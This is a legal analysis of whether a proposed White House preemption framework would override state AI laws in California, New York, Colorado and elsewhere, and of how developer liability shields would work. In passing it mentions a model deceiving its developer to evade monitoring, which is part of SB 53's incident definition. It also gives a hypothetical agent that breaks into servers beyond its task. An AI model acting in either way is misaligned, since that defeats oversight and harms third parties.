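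**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Kraus treats this reporting requirement as a rule about deployment and therefore considers it less likely to be preempted.

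The law's definition of an incident doesn't fit entirely neatly into Kraus's distinction, because it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That can happen months before release, and the state's reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. A court that followed Kraus's distinction might uphold the duty to report incidents involving released models but strike it down for unreleased ones.

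**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish or silence an employee working on safety risks who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protection before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

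No lawyer quoted here has said whether SB 53's whistleblower rules count as regulation of AI development. They govern how a company treats its staff, which is ordinarily employment law, but they apply only to frontier developers. If they were preempted, California's general whistleblower statute would still protect an employee who reported a violation of the law, but it would not clearly protect one who reported a dangerous model whose developer had broken no law. SB 53 was meant to fill that gap.

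Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violating the law's transparency and reporting rules, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. If Congress preempted one of these rules, the penalty for violating it would disappear too.

Kilpatrick instead describes the law's safety plans, incident reports and penalties together as governing the development of frontier models, and concludes that the law would be preempted. Just Security also expects reporting duties to be preempted, and lists safety laws that "impose reporting requirements on frontier AI developers" as chief among the White House's targets. WilmerHale, another law firm, is more guarded, saying in its post *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that federal policymakers "may seek to limit, displace,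 or standardize" such laws.

Kraus's view fits the framework's wording better, since requiring a report about an accident with a product already on sale is hard to describe as regulating "AI development." SB 53 could also survive in part, because its severability clause keeps the rest of the law in force if one provision is invalidated. But Kilpatrick's view may be closer to what the administration wants, and a bill could preempt the incident-reporting requirement on other grounds, such as the general test of undue burden.

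### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, a week after the White House released its framework. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed that date on November 10.

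The amendment brought the Act much closer to SB 53. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires safety plans on the same ten subjects, though in New York they must be described "in detail". The main differences are in reporting, registration and enforcement.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
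| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

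Kilpatrick expects the framework to preempt New York's law as well as California's. The law firm Davis Polk does not make that prediction, but it describes the safety plans as governing development, among other things, which would support an argument for preemption. Kraus does not discuss New York's law, but his distinction between safety plans and incident reports would apply to it too, because the two states' provisions are so similar.

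New York's registration rule has no counterpart in California. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. No lawyer quoted here has singled out this rule, but of all the provisions in the two laws, it fits most easily under the White House's ban because it makes filing a condition of developing a model. It may also be among the least burdensome to obey, which would help New York under a test of undue burden but not under the flat ban. New York could remove most of this conflict by deleting the word "develop" from the rule.

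*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, calls the Act "another unique state standard" and finds it in tension with the administration's campaign against a patchwork of state laws, but makes no forecast about preemption. The two incident deadlines are a fair example of the patchwork. They do not conflict, because a company that reports to both states within 72 hours will normally satisfy both. But New York's deadline becomes the national one in practice, which is what R Street objects to.

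New York may also go further. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting requirements. Two bills published by the New York State Senate would add to the Act. One, by State Senator Andrew Gounardes, would make the office set minimum standards for safety plans by July 2028. The other would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check that they were following their plans. Labs choose their own precautions under the current Act, but the state would choose some of them if it set minimum standards, which would make it very hard to argue that New York was not regulating development.

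### California's training-data disclosure law

AB 2013, an older California law, applies to small companies as well as large ones, including those that don't develop frontier models. Before making a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, a developer must post documentation on its website about the data it used to train the system. According to the California Legislature's summary, the requirement covers systems released since January 1, 2022, and applies again whenever the developer releases a substantial modification.

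None of the lawyers quoted here has assessed AB 2013 against the framework, although Kilpatrick's estimate that the framework would preempt "all other state laws" on AI development would include it. The framework's wording could be read either to preempt AB 2013 or to spare it. Choosing training data is plainly part of development. But AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data only when they offer a system to the public, and it doesn't restrict what data they use.

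Whether the framework would preempt AB 2013 depends on what it means to "regulate" development. The law would be preempted if any legal duty about the work counts as regulation, but not if regulation means controlling how developers do the work. A company arguing for the broader meaning could point out that disclosure affects developers' behavior. Copyright owners might use the documentation to find out whether a developer had trained on their work, and a developer that expected lawsuits might choose different data. The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was also supposed to include some disclosure rules.

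### Two hard cases

AB 2013 is one of several laws that concern development but apply when a model is released. Just Security uses two hypothetical examples to show how much trouble courts would have classifying such laws. The trouble would be greatest under a bill in Congress that would preempt only laws on development, because the classification would then decide whether a law is preempted.

The first is a state law requiring developers to audit their training data for bias before they release a model to consumers. Suppose a company audits the data for a model that ranks job applicants and finds very few successful applicants over 50. If the law requires the company to correct the problem, the company must collect more data and retrain the model. The state has then changed how the company develops its product, which is a strong argument for preemption. The state would reply that it regulates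 only the release, because the company may still train and study any model it wants and sell it in other states without an audit.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar reply in its 2012 decision on meat inspection. One of the California rules in that case banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Court treated the ban as a rule about how slaughterhouses operate, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by wording it as a ban on sales. California's later pork law, also worded as a ban on sales, survived in *Ross*, but the producers in that case relied on the Constitution, not on a federal statute that preempted the law. If a federal law barred states from regulating AI development, a state requirement for an audit and correction would probably be preempted. If the company only had to publish the audit, the question would be closer, much as it is for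 AB 2013.

In Just Security's other example, a state requires developers to report their safety testing but does not require them to do any. A company can comply by reporting that it ran no tests, so the requirement is hard to call control over development. But testing is part of development, and having to report it can influence how much a company does. A company might run more tests to avoid the embarrassment of reporting none, or fewer to avoid publishing a bad result.

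SB 53 goes further than the hypothetical reporting law. Its transparency reports summarize assessments that the developer carried out under its own safety plan, but the state requires the plan and penalizes the developer for departing from it. A judge could therefore uphold the reporting law and still find that SB 53's safety plans regulate development, but it would make little sense to uphold the safety plan requirement and strike down the reporting law.

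### Models that keep learning after release

All these distinctions rest on the assumption that development ends before deployment begins. Just Security argues that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, "do not neatly separate into development and deployment phases". Some agents can retrieve new data and adjust their own parameters while they work.

An agent that retrieves data is easier to classify than one that adjusts its own weights. Looking up a customer's file or keeping notes for the next conversation changes the agent's later behavior but not its weights, so this looks like ordinary use. An agent that adjusts its weights is being trained, and training is the core of development.

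Suppose a bank runs a customer-service agent that updates its weights each night from the day's conversations. A state requires the bank to test after each update whether the agent has begun giving customers false information about fees. If the update counts as development, the White House's ban would rule out the test, even if it took only five minutes. If it counts as part of using the agent, the state could argue that such a short test does not "unduly" burden the bank. The bank would therefore have good reason to claim that it develops AI, even if it had never considered itself a developer.

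Using AI and developing it are also hard to separate inside the labs. IT之家 reports McCandlish's observation that AI is taking on more of the research into better algorithms. A lab whose agents run experiments to improve its next model is doing both at once. SB 53's definition of deployment does not resolve this, because it covers only making a model available to someone else. The law covers the risks of internal use separately, through confidential summaries that large developers send to the state. As AI research became automated, this reporting duty would be the first part of SB 53 to shift from regulating use to regulating development, because the internal use it covers would increasingly consist of building new models.

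## State penalties on developers for other people's misuse

Even if states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, they could still influence it by making developers pay when their models cause harm. The White House proposes to limit this power too, so that no state could "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Proskauer calls this "something like a liability shield". How much it would protect developers depends on how courts would interpret its wording.

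### What the words cover

In everyday English, a state penalizes a company by fining or prosecuting it. Damages that the company pays to a fraud victim are compensation rather than a penalty, even though state law requires the payment. The White House could have used a broader term, such as "open-ended liability", which it warns Congress against elsewhere in the framework. If "penalize" has its everyday meaning, the shield would protect developers from attorneys general but not from most private lawsuits.

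WilmerHale reads the word more broadly, paraphrasing it as "imposing liability". So does *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The *Geier* airbag case gives this reading some support, because the Supreme Court accepted that a private negligence suit can obstruct federal policy much as a state regulation can. Even under the narrow reading, lawyers would argue over punitive damages, which go to a private plaintiff but are meant to punish.

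The most obvious "third party" is a person who misuses a chatbot, but Proskauer's description, "users or downstream actors", would also include deployers. If an employer bought a hiring model and used it to reject older applicants illegally, the developer could claim protection from any state penalty for its own part in the discrimination, because a third party broke the law. Kraus cites Colorado's original AI Act, which required developers to guard against discrimination by their customers, as an example of a state law that increases developers' exposure to such penalties.

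The conduct must also be "unlawful". If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes injure his family, he has probably broken no law, so the shield would not apply. It would apply if he had asked which products make toxic fumes in order to poison them. The developer would therefore have more protection when a user commits a crime than when its chatbot misinforms him. This distinction has some precedent, since courts have often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the link between a product's maker and the injury.

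The hardest question may be whether a penalty is "for" someone else's misuse. A state that fines a developer for omitting a safeguard can argue that it is punishing the company's own failure, while the developer can reply that nobody would have been hurt without the criminal. Tran expects specific design duties to survive, such as California's requirement that operators of companion chatbots have crisis-prevention protocols. An operator without a protocol has broken that rule regardless of what any user did. A duty to keep monitoring users and adapt safeguards to their behavior would be easier to challenge, and Tran thinks legislatures might therefore write only narrow rules.

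### Section 230 and the firearms statute

Cooper and colleagues compare the proposal to two existing federal shields, one for online platforms and one for gun manufacturers.

The first is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. For example, the victim of a libelous post can sue the person who wrote it but not the website that carried it. The law has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and certain sex-trafficking claims, and states may enforce laws that are consistent with it.

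A service has no such protection for content it is responsible for creating, even "in part". This is a problem for AI developers because chatbots generate their own answers. Tran found that no company had seriously raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. When a radio host sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation law instead. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts*, a federal court in California held in two cases involving Meta that it was a question of fact whether the company had contributed enough to the content to lose its protection.

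The White House's version would avoid that question because, as Proskauer explains, it limits state penalties for unlawful conduct, whereas Section 230 concerns who counts as the publisher of content. A developer could therefore be protected even if its model wrote every word of a scam email. Proskauer thinks the two would serve a similar purpose by "breaking the chain of liability" between the company and the wrongdoer. But it says the White House's version would not give developers full immunity, because states could still enforce their general laws.

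The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is a closer match. Congress passed it after Chicago and other cities sued gun companies over the costs of gun violence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). The text in the U.S. Code bars civil and administrative actions against gun manufacturers and sellers over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of their products. It lists the relief it blocks, including damages, punitive damages, injunctions, fines and penalties. A court comparing that list with the single word "penalize" might conclude that Congress mentions damages when it means to block them.

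The firearms statute has six exceptions. People can still sue:

- a person convicted of knowingly supplying a gun for a crime;
- a seller who negligently entrusted a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or whose violation of a safety law amounts to negligence;
- a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm;
- a company that breached a contract or warranty;
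- a company whose gun had a defect in design or manufacture, unless someone fired it in a deliberate criminal act.

The sixth exception lets the U.S. attorney general enforce federal gun laws.

Courts have disagreed about the exception for gun companies that broke a sales or marketing law. Two federal appeals courts refused to apply it to violations of general nuisance law, while claims based on firearms-specific statutes have fared better. But Connecticut's Supreme Court let families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims sue under the state's general unfair-trade law. The White House's approach to AI is nearly the reverse. Its carve-out protects general laws from preemption but not AI-specific ones, so a developer that broke a state AI safety statute might be better protected than a gun maker that broke a state gun-sales statute.

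| | Section 230 | Firearms statute | White House proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Online services and their users | Gun makers, sellers and trade associations | AI developers |
| What triggers it | Content from someone else | Criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun | A third party's unlawful conduct involving a model |
| Private suits for damages | Blocked | Blocked | Unclear |
| Federal civil claims | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Unaffected |
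| Design defects | No express exception | Excepted, unless the shooting was a deliberate crime | Not mentioned |

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted".

In its 2025 bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that the AI itself was responsible. Its main example was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own mistakes. The airline lost and had to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. Two business groups objected that the bill might also keep out evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was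 at fault. The final text, as printed in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, expressly allows all of this.

Because of that allowance, AB 316 hardly conflicts with the proposed shield. A developer sued in California can still blame the criminal who misused its model. Kraus, discussing the White House's proposal, observes that AB 316 "doesn't create liability so much as remove a shield against it". A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong.

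AB 316 might still be preempted on other grounds. It applies only to AI, so the carve-out for general laws might not exempt it, and Kilpatrick's broad estimate would include it. Losing the law would probably matter little in practice, because developers would regain only an argument that is not known to have succeeded.

### Chatbots, suicide and the developer's own design

Negligence and product-liability law are much older than AI, and Just Security expects the framework to leave them in place unless states amend them to single out AI. The proposed shield could still limit how plaintiffs use these laws against developers.

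The framework's limit on these penalties should matter least in suits over suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a teenager's family alleged that months of manipulative conversations with a defectively designed chatbot led to his death. A federal judge in Florida let the claims proceed in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reads the ruling as treating the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that this question stayed open and that the case settled before the court reached the merits. Because of the settlement, *Garcia* shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge.

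In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, all against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims include negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deliberately encouraging suicide, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026).

As the framework is worded, the shield would not apply to a typical suit of this kind, because the person harmed was the user, suicide is not generally a crime, and the alleged wrong is the company's own design. Developers have other defenses. According to Just Security, they argue that chatbots are services, which product-liability law does not cover, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy.

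The shield would matter much more when a user attacks someone else. Victims' families have sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later asked the court to dismiss three suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The families are suing over what ChatGPT did, but their injuries came from the gunman's crime. If "penalize" includes damages, a federal shield would therefore give OpenAI a much simpler defense than either of these arguments.

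States have also begun to sue. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and has asked a court to stop the company from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Seeking that order because of users' crimes would come close to what the White House wants to forbid, and the order would also regulate AI development. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, and many of their claims resemble those in their earlier cases against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Claims that a company deceived its own customers would be much safer from preemption, because they don't depend on what a third party did.

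### A fraudster clones a voice

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that copies voices, and a separate company builds an app on it. A fraudster uploads a short recording of a young man, telephones his grandmother in the copied voice and persuades her to send $15,000 for bail. No lawyer quoted here has analyzed such a case. Applying the framework's wording gives these results:

| Who brings the case | Against whom | Under which law | Effect of the proposed shield |
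|---|---|---|---|
| State prosecutor | Fraudster | Theft and fraud statutes | None |
| Grandmother | Fraudster | Common-law fraud | None |
| Grandson | Fraudster | State law on copying a person's voice | None, though the law could be preempted for singling out AI |
| Attorney general or grandmother | App company | Consumer-protection or negligence law | None, unless the company counts as a developer |
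| Attorney general | Developer | Consumer-protection law, for a fine | Probably blocked, unless the carve-out for general laws prevails |
| Grandmother | Developer | Negligence or product liability, for damages | Blocked only if "penalize" includes damages |

The app company has the most to gain from a dispute over who counts as a developer. If it adjusted the model to copy accents better, it could claim to be one and ask for the same protection.

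The attorney general's case against the developer would depend on what the company did wrong. If the only complaint were that the developer's model made the fraud possible, the fine would look like punishment for the fraudster's conduct. If the developer had falsely advertised that the model refused to copy a voice without consent, the state could fine the company for that lie even if nobody had lost any money.

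Federal agencies could also act, because the White House's proposal restricts only the states. But the FTC may be reluctant to bring such a case. In December 2025 it canceled an order that had banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews. Proskauer quotes the FTC's explanation that the order had condemned a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

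### Foreseeable misuse and open-ended liability

Just Security mainly objects that state law has long held manufacturers accountable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. For example, a voice model that requires no proof of consent would predictably attract scammers. Often, only the developer can fix the problem for every app at once. Senator Dianne Feinstein made a similar argument against the firearms bill in 2005, noting that companies are generally liable for their own negligence "even if others are liable as well".

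Supporters of a shield reply that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to be responsible for all of them. The same voice model can narrate audiobooks or speak for a patient who has lost the ability to talk. A developer facing unpredictable verdicts might withdraw it, or restrict it so heavily that honest users would stop using it. Supporters of the firearms statute feared that a single successful lawsuit could destroy the industry. Opponents answered that only 57 of 10 million tort suits over a decade had involved gun companies. The Congressional Research Service also cites a study finding that the statute increased handgun production and sales, which is some evidence that liability reduces supply.

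The reply is a stronger objection to liability for merely releasing a capable model than to liability for omitting a cheap safeguard. Negligence law already separates the two to some extent, because a plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable care would have prevented it. Congress could also borrow the limit in the firearms statute's list of purposes, which refers to harm "solely caused" by misuse of a product that worked as intended. The White House's proposal has no such limit, so a developer could claim protection even if its own carelessness contributed to the harm.

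### AI agents

WilmerHale considers it an open question how policymakers would limit liability for misuse as AI agents become more common. Cooper and colleagues find that the framework addresses human misuse but does not cover in detail AI that acts under little human control. Senators of both parties have pushed to make developers and users of advanced models liable for misuse, partly to discourage attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

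An AI agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even when no person has committed a crime. Suppose a user asks an agent to recover an old photo account, and the agent breaks into the photo company's servers. The user never intended a break-in and may have broken no law. The agent is not a legal person, so it is hard to call it a "third party". Read literally, the shield would not apply, and in California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The developer's best defense would be to show that its customer told the agent to break in.

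## State burdens on using AI for lawful activity

Most businesses that use AI buy it from someone else. For a lender or an employer, the important part of Section VII is therefore the White House's request that no state "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything people may lawfully do without it.

The first question under this wording is whether what the business is doing would be legal without AI. Forging a signature with a pen is a crime, so the clause would let a state punish someone who forges one with an image generator. Choosing whom to hire is legal, so a state law that makes it harder to choose with AI is open to challenge. The burden on AI consists of the rules that apply only when AI is used, and a judge would have to decide whether that burden is undue.

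Kraus thinks the clause treats the use of AI as an extension of liberties Americans already have. He compares it with the "Right to Compute" bills that have advanced in several state legislatures, one of which became law in Montana. Montana's law gives judges more guidance than the clause does. It requires restrictions on lawful computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, so courts must consider why the state acted.

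The framework's only qualifier is the word "unduly", and two law firms' summaries omit it. Ropes & Gray says the plan would stop states from "regulating" the use of AI for lawful activity, while Consumer Finance Monitor, Ballard Spahr's blog, says it would stop states from burdening that use. If Congress also omitted the word, even a state requirement for a one-line notice might be preempted.

### A lender replaces its loan officer

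Suppose a Denver finance company with 80 employees makes personal loans. A loan officer reads each application and decides whether to approve it. Lending is legal, but federal law already limits how the company lends. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits, and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. If the company relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the applicant, who can then dispute any errors with the credit bureau.

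The company now buys a model to score the applications and decide in the officer's place. The federal rules still apply, and Colorado's original AI Act, signed in 2024, would have added many more. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a decision about lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

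Under the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the lender would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differences in treatment or impact. It would also have had to:

- run a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of recognized standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
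- complete an impact assessment of the model at least once a year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification;
- review the model every year to make sure it was not discriminating;
- describe its high-risk systems, and how it managed their risks, on its website;
- tell applicants before the decision that it was using AI, and for what purpose;
- give rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible;
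- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the model had discriminated.

Each assessment had to describe the model's purpose, inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. It also had to analyze the risk of discrimination and explain what the lender had done about it. A lender that followed all these rules was presumed to have used reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

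The company that built the model had its own duty of care. It had to give the lender a summary of the training data, a description of how it tested for discrimination, and whatever else the lender needed for its assessment. It also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold. If it learned that one of these systems had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to warn the attorney general and its known customers.

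Some lenders would have been exempt from most of these requirements. A business with fewer than 50 employees would not have needed the risk program, the assessments or the website statement if it used the model as intended and did not train it on its own data, among other conditions. A bank would have counted as compliant if its examiners applied AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's. The Denver company is too large for the small-business exemption and has no bank examiner.

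Federal law already bans discriminatory lending and imposes most of the duty to give reasons. The state law adds the risk program, the assessments, the advance notice, the appeal and the report to the attorney general. The company had none of these added duties when a loan officer made the decisions, even if the officer was more prejudiced than the model. With the model, it would have had to do the paperwork even if it had never discriminated against anyone.

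Colorado could reply that a faulty model is more dangerous than a biased loan officer because it affects every applicant, not just those one officer handles, and because lawyers can't question it under oath. The state could also argue that a rule isn't undue merely because it doesn't apply to the old way of doing something, since people need a license to drive, for example, but not to walk on the same road.

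Lenders would answer that federal law already punishes discrimination by any method. If the extra paperwork leads a company to keep its loan officer instead of using AI, applicants may get a less fair decision. The framework does not settle this argument, because it does not specify whether the rules for AI must match those for humans or may be somewhat stricter.

### The verdicts on Colorado's original Act

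Every lawyer quoted here who assessed Colorado's law against the framework used the 2024 text, which was then due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

Kraus's argument is the closest to the lender example. He thought the clause on lawful uses "may be aimed at" laws like Colorado's, because humans making the same decisions must obey anti-discrimination law but "do not face Colorado's extra layer of procedural requirements". He also warned in April that there was a good chance legislators would soon amend Colorado's Act.

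Reed Smith, a law firm, was about as cautious, writing that the Act "could be" in the "preemption crosshairs". It pointed to the impact assessments, the annual reviews and the consumer's rights to review and correction. The firm contrasted the White House's preference for light regulation with "rigid compliance mandates", but did not tie its view to any one phrase in Section VII.

Kilpatrick was much firmer, concluding that if Congress followed the framework, it would preempt the Act. But Kilpatrick relied on the framework's ban on states regulating AI development, and treated Colorado's law as a broader law of the same kind as the frontier-model laws in California and New York. Consumer Finance Monitor made a similar argument more cautiously, saying the Act "could be rendered unenforceable" if Congress adopted broad language against state regulation of "AI development".

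The development argument fits only part of the Act. A duty to document training data and tests for bias arguably regulates development, but most of the lender's duties concerned a finished product it had bought. A court applying only the development ban might therefore have struck down the developer's duties and kept the lender's. The lender would then have had to assess a model without any right to the information it needed from the developer.

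Ropes & Gray wrote that state laws on algorithmic discrimination, transparency and accountability "could be preempted" if Congress enacted the framework's ideas. It gave Colorado, California, Texas and Utah as examples of states with algorithmic accountability statutes, but did not assess Colorado's Act separately.

Whether the clause on lawful uses would preempt the Act depended on the meaning of "unduly". Just Security's objection to the general test applies here too, because a judge would have no precedent for deciding how much annual paperwork is too much.

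*Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*, from lawsnap, a newsletter for lawyers, suggests that the Act might also have partly survived as a consumer-protection law. Colorado had placed the Act in its consumer-protection code and made violations an unfair trade practice. That would have helped the Act survive only if the carve-out for general laws also covered a statute written about AI.

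### Colorado's 2026 replacement

Governor Polis wanted changes to the 2024 Act even as he signed it, calling it a "complex compliance regime" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). He later formed a working group to revise it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulating AI, a concern the firm also sees in the administration's preemption campaign.

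According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement for the 2024 Act on May 1. The House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate gave final approval on May 12 by 34 to 1. Polis signed it two days later. Lawyers had connected the 2024 Act with this part of the framework more often than any other state law, but it will now never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) noted.

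The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used in decisions about people. It applies only when the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result. Legislators dropped legal services from the list of covered decisions and removed the duty of care, the risk program, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general.

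The change for the Denver lender is large:

| | Loan officer | Model under the 2024 Act | Model under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | No special notice | Notice sent directly to the applicant | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a refusal | Reasons, under federal law | Reasons, the model's role, and the type and sources of data | The model's role, within 30 days, and how to request more information |
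| Errors in the data | Applicant disputes them with the credit bureau | Lender must offer correction | Lender must offer correction |
| Review by a human | No right to a second look | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Impact assessment | No | Every year | No |
| Report to the attorney general | No | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | No |

Developers still have to document a system's intended uses, limitations and categories of training data, and tell customers about material updates. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed.

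No lawyer quoted here has assessed Colorado's 2026 law against the framework. Judging by the framework's wording, the law is much safer from preemption than the 2024 Act. A lender can add a brief statement about the AI model it used to the rejection notice it already sends under federal law. If that notice covers everything Colorado requires, the lender doesn't need to send another.

Colorado's human review requirement is the heaviest duty left. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and may not simply defer to the model. A lender that bought a model to save on staff would have to keep someone trained to do these reviews. But the duty applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company would have trouble proving that it was an undue burden.

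Colorado's new definition also makes it less obvious what to compare the AI with. Suppose the lender replaces its model with a scorecard program that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts twenty for a missed payment. The program does not learn from data, and few people would call it AI. But it still uses computation to turn personal data into a score, so Colorado's notices and rights would probably apply. The model then bears an extra burden compared with the loan officer but not compared with the scorecard, and the framework's phrase "without AI" could mean either.

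Colorado now also divides fault between the developer and the deployer in lawsuits under state anti-discrimination laws. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. This makes it easier for Colorado to argue that it is holding developers responsible for their own conduct instead of penalizing them for a deployer's.

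The law's burden will depend partly on the attorney general's rules, which were still in draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft were unworkable in practice and that the state had published no estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. A judge applying an undue-burden test to the law would want a state estimate of compliance costs, and without one might have to rely on figures from the two sides.

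### Hiring laws and other rules on automated decisions

Few lawyers have published opinions on whether the framework would preempt other states' automated-decision laws. Unless a firm is named, the conclusions below come from applying the framework's wording to each law.

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment decisions. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and must tell employees when they use AI for these decisions.

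Most of the Illinois law fits within the framework, because an employer can already break federal civil-rights law by using a hiring test that unintentionally screens out a protected group, with or without AI. But federal law allows an employer to defend such a test as a business necessity, and HB 3773 does not explicitly include that defense. An employer with a strong business reason for its model could therefore argue that Illinois forbids it from doing with AI what federal law would allow without AI. The notice requirement adds a small burden.

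New York City's Local Law 144 is more exposed to preemption. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

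Employers do not have to hire an auditor every year to check their human recruiters, so the audit is almost entirely a burden on AI. It resembles the assessments that Kraus singled out in Colorado. In the city's favor, the law sets no pass mark, so an employer with poor results may keep using the tool, at the risk of a discrimination suit. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, so a company can avoid the audit by giving the tool's score little weight.

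The framework mentions state laws but not city laws. It would be strange for Congress to stop New York State from requiring an audit while letting New York City require one, and the 2025 House moratorium covered states' political subdivisions as well as states.

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decisions that take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. A business must notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its decision about them and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, that the two states have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules apply only to businesses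 covered by its privacy act, so many automated systems may fall outside them.

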